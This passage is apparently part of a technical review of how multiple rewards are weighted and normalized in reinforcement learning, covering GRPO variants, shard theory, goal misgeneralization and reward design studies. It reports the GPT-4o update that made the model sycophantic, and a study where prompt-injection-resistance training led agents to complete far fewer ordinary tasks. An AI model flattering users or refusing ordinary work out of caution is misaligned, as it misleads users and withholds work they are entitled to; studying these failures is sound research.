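Answer B makes a perfect tool call but breaks the format. GRPO makes it more likely, while GDPO makes it less likely, almost as strongly as it does for answer D, whose call is completely wrong. Format matters this much under GDPO because of the spread of the scores in this group, where three of the four answers had the right format, rather than a weight someone chose.

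A designer can approximately restore the priority by weighting the normalized rewards. For this prompt, a weight ratio of about 5.7 to 1 in favor of correctness would recover the original trade-off between the rewards. Another prompt would need a different ratio, because the rewards for its answers would have different standard deviations.

GDPO improved both format and accuracy in the experiment, so losing the original reward ranges did no visible harm. Those ranges may not have reflected anyone's considered priorities, because Liu and colleagues took the reward functions from earlier work on tool calling. If a designer has chosen the ranges deliberately, however, GDPO overrides that choice.

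### When one reward is much easier to earn

Liu and colleagues also tried to make correctness matter more in mathematics by reducing the weight on length. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

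They blame the difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much faster than it can learn to solve hard problems. In their runs, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weight on a reward. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, their totals differ only by the length reward times its weight. The weight then appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model toward short wrong answers as hard as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing, so it does not cancel, but the correctness reward still does not counter the push toward short answers, because it is the same for every answer in the group.

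Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *LightningRL* with models that write several tokens at once. They rewarded correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with −1, and added a reward for speed. Because the coarse accuracy reward hid small differences in speed, they normalized each reward separately. But when every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated and encouraged fast wrong answers. They therefore replace any prompt whose answers are all wrong or all about equally fast. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed.

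Liu and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their conditional length reward gives the point for brevity only if the answer is also correct. With a length weight of w, the totals are as follows:

| Answer | Ordinary length reward | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |

With the conditional reward, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one for any positive w, much like a lexicographic rule that uses the second objective only to break ties. GDPO's rescaling can't reverse this order, because an answer can no longer gain the length reward by giving up correctness. When every answer in a group is wrong, the length reward also doesn't push the model toward shorter answers.

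On the AIME, the conditional reward raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Only the GDPO result exceeded the model's 55.4% accuracy before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, to 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO. Reward weights became more reliable, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

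The designer has to decide which reward comes first. If the harder reward gives partial credit, the designer also has to choose the score at which the easier reward becomes available. In the programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used a similar condition in *BalCapRL* to train models that describe images. Their rewards measured how many statements in a description were correct, how much of a reference description it covered, and how well it read. A model can raise its coverage score by writing too much, or its correctness score by writing too little, so they gave the reward for good writing only when the length was within a set range relative to the reference. They preferred this to a penalty that grows steadily with the difference in length, because such a penalty could push the model toward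 the reference length before it had explored alternatives. They normalized the three rewards separately before weighting them.

### Normalizing noisy scores

A program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same verdict every time, but a reward model's scores contain errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as the answer's true quality plus noise, so the variance of the scores is roughly the sum of the variances of true quality and noise.

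Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt. If the quality of a prompt's answers has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up 4% of the reward variance. If the answers are nearly equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise makes up 94%. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation gives both prompts the same influence on training, although the second prompt's rewards are almost all noise.

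Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with a reward model scoring eight answers per prompt. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares its answers with a reference model's. On creative writing prompts from another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics, where the reward was 0 or 1 and free of noise, the division made little difference.

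This seems to contradict the tool-calling experiment, in which removing the division left the model unable to follow the format, but the two tests used different kinds of rewards. Li and colleagues used a single noisy reward, so removing the division could not reduce another reward's influence. The tool-calling test used two rewards with different ranges and little noise. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so it should amplify the noise in each reward model's scores separately. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, so the evidence against using it on noisy scores is indirect.

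DARLING trains a model to write answers that are both good and varied. It multiplies the quality score by a diversity score between 0 and 1, because adding scores on different scales could let one dominate. As with the Nash product, rescaling either score doesn't change the ranking. Normalizing the two rewards and then adding them worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval against 55.2% for multiplication. But the product depends on where zero lies. If a reward model gives an answer a negative score, a higher diversity score lowers the product, which penalizes the answer for being different.

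### CorrGRPO and the size of the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, object to a different part of GRPO, the denominator it uses to normalize rewards. The variance of a sum of rewards equals the sum of all their variances and covariances, so the reward with the widest range can determine almost the whole denominator. In their example with three rewards, the third has a variance of 14.2 and accounts for 91% of the total of 15.6. The other two are almost perfectly correlated, but that hardly affects the total.

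CorrGRPO replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m} \rho_{lm}}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between rewards l and m across the group. In the example, the correlations add up to 5.4, so the denominator is 2.3 instead of 3.9, and this prompt's advantages become 1.7 times as large.

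CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so unlike GDPO it preserves the designer's weights and ranges, but it also can't correct a badly chosen exchange rate. Within a prompt, it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same number, which changes how much the prompt counts but not which answers are favored. With a single reward, the denominator is 1, so the method is GRPO without the division. A prompt whose answers get nearly the same reward then counts for little, which should limit the amplification of noise that Li and colleagues described.

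The correlations also correct only partly for duplicate rewards. If a designer uses the same reward twice and no others, the numerator and denominator both double, so the ratio stays the same. If there is a third, different reward, the duplicated one still counts twice in the numerator, as a duplicated module does when an agent chooses by summing across modules.

CorrGRPO's first test was a programming task with seven rewards. Their weights ranged from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.60 for passing all tests, and a program could earn the later rewards in the chain only after the earlier ones. GDPO would give the syntax reward the same weight as the test reward unless the designer reapplied the weights after normalizing. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

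| Parameters of the model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GDPO did better than GRPO here only with the largest model, so its advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiments doesn't carry over to every set of rewards. Combining GDPO with CorrGRPO didn't help much either. Using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's final step lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

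Another test rewarded agents both for completing a user's task and for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. An agent can avoid such attacks by doing very little. Qwen2.5-7B completed 64.8% of ordinary tasks on one benchmark before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. On the benchmark used for training, CorrGRPO let slightly more attacks succeed than GRPO did, 1.3% against 0.3%, but on another benchmark it cut successful attacks from 13.5% to 6.2%.

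### SAW and rewards the model has already learned

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, argue that fixed weights work poorly because a model learns some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every answer earns a particular reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise. In GRPO, this noise is added to the total reward and can hide a small but real difference in another reward. In GDPO, normalization magnifies the noise until the mastered reward has as much influence as one the model is still learning. In one example, differences of 0.05 in a mastered reward become 1.41 after normalization and reverse the order of two answers.

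During GRPO training on the tool-calling task, the format reward stayed near zero until the correctness reward leveled off after 25 to 30 steps. The wider range of the correctness reward probably contributed to this order.

SAW recalculates the weights at every step. A reward's weight is proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean:

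$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

Multiplying a reward by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. SAW therefore first shifts rewards that can be negative so that their lowest possible value is about zero. A designer can multiply the result by fixed priority weights.

The formula gives the most weight to the reward the model earns least often. A 0-or-1 reward that 90% of answers earn has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for a ratio of 0.33. One that 10% of answers earn has the same standard deviation but a ratio of 3, so it gets nine times the weight. This helps when the model can still learn to earn the rarer reward. But the formula would also give most of the weight to a reward that is nearly impossible to earn, or to a noisy reward with a low average, because the ratio measures spread, not reliability.

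The gains were small. The table shows accuracy on a newer version of the tool-calling test, in percent.

| Parameters of the model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion | 36.3 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

These are averages over four evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. GDPO scored below GRPO for the larger model, whereas Liu and colleagues had found GDPO 1.7 points ahead over five training runs. On summarizing online posts, where a judge gave up to 20 points, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1. SAW added less than 3% to the training time, while a method that compares the rewards' gradients added about 160–190%. He and colleagues tested only pairs of rewards. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reweights advantages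 based on how well the model has already mastered each reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a change to the training rewards altered the behavior of GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The updated version, released on April 24 and 25, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

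OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behavior. The post examines an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

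A reward can lose influence in this way without anyone lowering its weight. Suppose a user describes a bad plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering one. The primary reward favors the frank answer by 1.0, and the feedback reward favors the flattering one by 0.4. In a plain sum, the frank answer wins by 0.6. If the training method normalizes each reward within this pair, the differences become equal and the two answers tie. Any further reward that favors agreeable answers then decides the outcome. OpenAI did not publish its weights or its normalization method, so the example shows only how such a shift can happen.

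OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but a small user trial gave positive results, and OpenAI released the update. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the new reward used. A model trained to earn those clicks should do well on that measure, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

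In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good.

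## Reward size and the strength of learned values in shard theory

A trained language model like GPT-4o mixes everything it learned from its rewards together in one set of weights, with no separate output for helpfulness or for user clicks. The same is true of an ordinary agent that learned about food and wolves from a single reward signal. Such an agent may still behave as if it had several drives, and shard theory tries to explain where those drives come from.

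### Reward as a way of building habits

In the online post series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory for both brains and artificial networks. Udell and Noosphere89 define a shard as a computation in a neural network that becomes active in certain contexts and steers behavior. When a shard leads to reward, training makes it more likely to become active in similar contexts. A baby who has often tasted juice might develop a juice shard, which makes the baby reach for a bottle in sight but otherwise has little effect.

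In shard theory, active shards "bid" on what the agent does. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes one version of this for networks that output action probabilities, in which each active shard adds to or subtracts from the score of each action, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent need not value reward itself. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up, but not pressing the button, which the robot has never done. On this view, the size of a reward only determines how strongly training changes the network and isn't a measure of how good the outcome is.

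Turner limits the argument to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) explains that these algorithms store behaviors that earned reward in the past, so the agent doesn't work out the most rewarding action each time. The original version of Turner's post said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, since it is not true in general. A policy gradient makes the rewarded action more likely by changing whichever weights affect it, and some of these weights may have had little to do with why the agent took the action.

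### What a larger reward does to a habit

Suppose the bunny is now a single policy network. Whenever it sees food, it either goes there and earns a reward of r, or stays put and earns nothing. If v is its score for going, it goes with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The average policy-gradient update, with learning rate α, is

$$\Delta v = \alpha\, r\, p\,(1-p)$$

Since the bunny expects a reward of rp, going has an advantage of only r(1 − p). As the bunny becomes more likely to go, the advantage shrinks, and so do the updates. The table shows how many encounters with food the bunny needs to reach each probability of going, starting from even odds with α = 0.01.

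| Probability of going | Advantage of going, r = 1 | Encounters needed, r = 1 | Encounters needed, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,330 | 133 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10,800 | 1,080 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 101,000 | 10,100 |

A reward ten times larger builds the habit ten times faster, but it doesn't make the score ten times larger. After 10,800 encounters, the score is about 4.6 with a reward of 1 and 7.0 with a reward of 10.

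Suppose the bunny learned to go to food for a reward of 10 and to its burrow for a reward of 1, in separate situations with 10,800 encounters each. If it then sees both at once and the scores carry over, it chooses food about 92% of the time. If it had met the burrow ten times as often during training, the two scores would be equal and it would choose each half the time. In this simple model, the strength of a habit depends on the reward multiplied by the number of encounters, so more encounters can make up for a smaller reward.

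An entropy bonus, which rewards random behavior, weakens the effect of frequency. With a bonus coefficient of τ, the score for a reward of r stops growing at r/τ. If τ is 0.5, the score levels off at 2 for a reward of 1 and at 4 for a reward of 2. Many versions of PPO also normalize advantages across each batch, but, as in GRPO, this cancels only the effect of scaling all the rewards by the same factor.

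### How earlier habits limit later ones

The effect of a reward also depends on what the agent has already learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents then had a second training stage with a different object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

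The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two goals. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage. If both goals shared a feature, such as the color red, agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature of the second goal gained much less value than it would have otherwise.

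Brown and Young's model reproduces this pattern. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training pushes the goal's value toward 1/τ by changing the values of the goal's features. Suppose 1/τ is 2, all features are equally easy to learn, and their values start at zero. The last row assumes that doubling a reward doubles 1/τ, as in the bunny's case.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
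|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond with twice the reward | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Because red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, the diamond gains less value. If the agent later chooses between a blue cross and a blue diamond, it picks the cross 62% of the time. Reversing the order of training makes it pick the diamond 62% of the time, and so does doubling the second reward.

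The last row is an extrapolation, since every goal in the experiment earned a reward of 1. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so the effect of order was small overall. Brown and Young used one network design and one random seed per agent.

### Experiments on conflicting goals

Very few experiments vary the size of one goal's reward and then test which of two learned goals wins. There is more evidence on how often the goals conflict. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a policy that always goes to the corner can count as nearly optimal.

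For example, suppose the cheese is away from its usual place in one maze in 1,000, and the maximum reward is 1. Ignoring the cheese in those mazes lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct the mistake. Multiplying the reward by 100 in the rare mazes would raise the maximum loss in average reward to 0.1. A larger reward could therefore compensate for rarity, but only if the designer knew which mazes to change.

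The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on random mazes did produce agents with the wrong goal. Training on mazes chosen to expose the agent's largest losses reduced the problem but didn't always eliminate it. Those losses are measured in reward, so in an agent with several drives, this method would tend to pick situations that matter to the drive with the largest rewards.

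*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies a similar risk when a reward function mistakenly rewards a subgoal as well as the goal itself. The agent is most likely to go wrong if it can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat the subgoal often. A goal worth 10 points that the agent reaches once every 100 steps brings in 0.1 per step, less than a subgoal that mistakenly earns 0.2 on every step.

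An agent can even pursue something that earns no reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that had to open chests with keys routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting the extra keys earned nothing and delayed the reward. Collecting keys had been useful during training, but keys had no reward of their own that a designer could have checked.

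Agents trained with the same rewards can also resolve a conflict differently. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, using the same reward and procedure but different random seeds. When the agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. The researchers traced much of this difference to which color channel of the image each agent had happened to use, since yellow appears in both the red and green channels. When they removed the background textures, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split about evenly.

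The clearest test of reward size measured its effect on learning rather than on preference. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) tested an agent that had to pick up a key, then spend time in a room with apples, and finally use the key to open a door. Raising the reward per apple from 1 to 10 increased the variance of the reward collected in that room from 25 to 361, and the agent took longer to learn to fetch the key. The agent never had to choose between the apples and the key, and the larger reward slowed learning by adding noise to the signal the agent needed to learn the key task.

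### Whether anyone can measure a bid

A designer can read and rescale the values that an explicit module outputs, but a shard has no such output. Many agents have a value network during training, but it usually predicts total reward rather than a separate value for each learned goal. To weaken a shard, a designer has to train the agent further or find and change the right parts of the network. Brown and Young cite earlier research that located circuits behind the goals of a maze-solving agent, so the second approach may be possible in small networks.

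Behavior alone doesn't show how much each shard contributed. If two shards add 3 and −1 to the score for going north, the agent acts as it would if each added 1. Testing each shard in a situation where the other is inactive could separate their contributions, provided that neither one's bid changes when both are active. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices are probably the closest anyone has come to measuring bids, but they describe preferences for objects and don't show which computations produced those preferences.

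*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* acknowledges that shard theory has no way yet to attach numbers to its concepts, and proposes treating shards as players in a game. One shard wants doughnuts and the other wants the agent to be thin. Each has a bidding power that depends on the context:

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
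| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing notable | 1 | 1 |

The post leaves open how to combine contexts. With a doughnut in each room, adding gives the doughnut shard 15 and the thinness shard 2, while multiplying gives 50 and 1. These numbers are invented, and the model does not derive them from rewards. According to the post, it would count against a shard model of a particular agent if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted what the agent does, or if the function were no simpler than a list of every situation and the action the agent takes there.

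Human drives are also hard to calibrate, although their strengths are part of the reward system itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn the way the brain does, notes that people's innate drives vary in strength. He thinks that setting almost any drive very high or very low causes serious psychological problems, and he wouldn't know how to find a good setting in between without empirical data. He adds that tuning an AI's drives is useless if every possible setting leads to dangerous behavior, so researchers first need a set of reward functions that includes some good ones.

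### One planner or many shards

Shard theory may describe only an early stage of an agent's development. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, some of its proponents expect the shards of a sufficiently reflective agent to notice that they work against each other. The shards might then agree on a single utility function, with each shard's weight depending on its chance of winning an open conflict. The agent would then have fixed exchange rates between its values, like those in Harsanyi's theorem, that depend on the rewards it received before the agreement.

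Participants in a March 2026 discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but that smarter models may become maximizers of a single goal or treat reward itself as the goal. Another was unsure whether the theory is meant to apply after the more goal-directed shards have taken over. An agent that pursued reward itself would treat the reward numbers as exchange rates, as the designer of a summed reward usually intends. Agents that plan with a learned model of the world already come closer to this. MuZero, for example, searches for actions with a high predicted value, so a predicted reward of 10 counts ten times as much as a predicted reward of 1.

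Another objection is that shard theory predicts little. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* notes that if a shard is a set of computations that led to reward, it is almost a tautology that training strengthens shards. Training also strengthens useless actions that the agent happened to take just before a reward, and these don't fit the definition. The post concludes that the theory is currently more useful as a way of thinking about training than as a source of testable predictions.

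A single value function could also explain most of the evidence. One score per object predicted most of the choices in Brown and Young's mazes, and their model is in effect one value function whose weights depend on training history. The two explanations should differ most when contexts are combined in new ways. If separate shards add their bids, and an agent learned about doughnuts and mirrors in separate rooms, its behavior in those rooms should predict its behavior in a room with both. A single value function could produce any response to the combined room, so that explanation makes no prediction without assumptions about how the network generalizes. Brown and Young's tests can't distinguish the two explanations, because their mazes never contained a third object that might have changed the agent's preference between the other two.

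## Hand-set reward numbers and how to measure which drive dominates

Nobody can read a shard's strength off a network, but the reward numbers that trained it can be inspected, and in most projects a person set them by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, changing the numbers after watching how the trained agent behaved. They then gave 30 experts an hour each to choose reward numbers for a small task, and studied their choices.

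### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

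Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have used the score as the reward, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for the rest, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties.

Booth and colleagues used exact planning to compute the best policy for each expert's reward function, so that they could distinguish badly chosen reward numbers from failures of learning. The best policy produced the intended behavior for 25 of the 30 functions when food and water were in neighboring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners, a failure rate of 53%.

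Most of the experts (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each condition was. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of individual conditions is sensible.

The agent adds up its rewards over time, and a trip to the food includes many low-reward steps. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the four-by-four grid. The agent walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, walks back and drinks. If it gets thirsty on the way out, it has to turn around. The table gives the resulting averages per trip.

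| Condition | Reward per step | Steps per trip | Points per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 6.74 | −6.74 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 | 6.51 | 1.95 |
| Only thirsty | −0.35 | 0.39 | −0.14 |
| Neither | 1 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Total | | 17.13 | −1.43 |

The agent does best by never eating. The trips earn about −0.08 points per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 if constant drinking prevents thirst, or 0.17 if thirst returns on a tenth of the steps.

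Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function worked when food and water were in neighboring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

### Numbers that work with only one setting

Experts tried about four reward functions each. Booth and colleagues tested every function with standard versions of three deep learning algorithms. They called an expert's final choice overfit if one of the functions the expert had discarded did much better with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. The tests did not use the experts' own algorithms and settings, so the 68% reflects how poorly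 the chosen reward functions transferred to other setups, not how well each expert's own agent did.

One expert discarded rewards of −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.1 for only hungry, −0.1 for only thirsty and 1 for neither, and used −5, 15, 5 and 100 instead. The final set is close to the discarded one multiplied by 100. A deep Q-network agent spent about 28 steps per episode without hunger under the discarded set and about 0.2 under the final set. Part of the difference may come from the changed ratios, but a hundredfold increase in scale can itself destabilize a network trained without normalization.

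In a larger experiment, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten tabular Q-learning agents on each function and ranked the functions by the agents' total score during training. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings with a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

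| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| γ of 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ of 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Some of this disorder is probably noise, since ten agents per reward function are too few to distinguish thousands of similar functions. The results for the extreme cases held when the researchers trained 1,000 agents on each. With rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, agents spent roughly 5,000 to 20,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at γ = 0.8. The discount factor also affects the balance between drives, so tuning it after the rewards changes that balance again.

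### How many crashes a driving reward allows

The right answer is known in the grid world but not for a self-driving car, so Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) needed another way to judge the reward numbers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, they reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents and studied ten of them closely. For the nine of those ten where it was possible, they calculated the total reward the car would get if it reached its destination, crashed halfway, or stayed parked.

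In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Another gave the car up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and took away 10 for a collision, so 0.2 seconds at the maximum speed reward made up for a crash. As with the drinking agent, a modest reward on every step outweighed a rare penalty that looked large by itself.

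The other two reward functions ranked the drives correctly, which leaves open how much risk they allowed. Knox and colleagues measured this with an indifference point, the probability p of a successful drive at which taking the trip and staying parked have the same expected return G:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two was for a car crossing an intersection. It gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing took 4 seconds and covered 20 meters, and that each attempt had a 20-second limit.

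| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The indifference point is p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Adding the half-finished crossing that ends in the crash gives about 5.6 crossings of 20 meters, so under this reward function driving beats staying parked if the car travels more than about 110 meters per collision.

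The figure also depends on the time limit. Under the 60-second limit that the same project used for intersections with blocked views, staying parked would lose the agent 3 points instead of 1, and the figure would fall to about 47 meters.

The most cautious of the nine functions allowed one collision per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared this with human drivers using police-reported crashes, and estimated the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. The rate the function allowed was 2,000 times the drunk teenager's, which implies about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and roughly 75,000 km for a sober one. Police reports miss minor collisions, but not enough of them to explain the difference.

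Reversing the same formula gives the penalty that a chosen level of risk requires. To match the drunk teenager, the intersection car would have to crash only once in about 100,000 crossings, which would require raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. One objection is that an agent that still drives badly would learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The shared network would also need protection from such large targets, for example through PopArt or bins.

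They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would give the objectives a common unit and make the exchange rates between them explicit. Some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Others, such as the price of a frightening ride, would take more work to estimate.

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the driving papers they reviewed still simply added the reward terms together, while others tuned weights by hand. The only method they found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' checks, and they objected that some of these are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

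### Reading an agent's priorities after training

An indifference point describes the reward function, but the trained agent may behave differently. A designer who trains one value head per reward can examine which rewards influence the agent's choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares two actions by subtracting one's value from the other's separately for each reward, which gives one action gap per drive.

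When an agent has many rewards, an explanation of its choice can limit the advantages it lists to the smallest set that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing a spacecraft's main engine is better than doing nothing by 5 for velocity, 4 for distance to the landing pad and 1 for crash risk, but worse by 6 for fuel. Velocity and distance together outweigh fuel, but neither does alone, so the explanation lists those two against fuel and omits crash risk.

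Their agent in the simulated *Lunar Lander* behaved much like this example. The task gives 100 points for a safe landing and −100 for a crash, plus smaller rewards for being slow, upright and close to the pad. Even near the ground, the velocity and distance rewards determined nearly all its choices, and the landing and crash rewards had hardly any effect. The agent landed safely, so its score alone would not have revealed this.

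These explanations are only as good as the values behind them, and modules trained by ordinary Q-learning have the flaw that Russell and Zimdars found. In a grid world, an agent built this way stood next to the largest treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold module valued every move that didn't end the episode, because it expected to collect gold afterwards, and the agent never went to get it. Sarsa modules avoid this error but learn the values of a policy that still makes random exploratory moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore update every module toward the action that is best for the total:

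$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

They prove that when values are stored in tables, this version of Q-learning converges to the best policy for the summed reward and to each module's correct values under that policy.

### Removing one drive

Another way to measure a drive's influence is to remove it from the sum and see whether the choice changes. In the earlier example, the bunny goes south when the wolf module's rewards are multiplied by six. It still goes south without the food module, but it goes north without the wolf module. The food module has no influence on this choice, although the bunny still learns that module's values and the designer still gives it a weight of 1.

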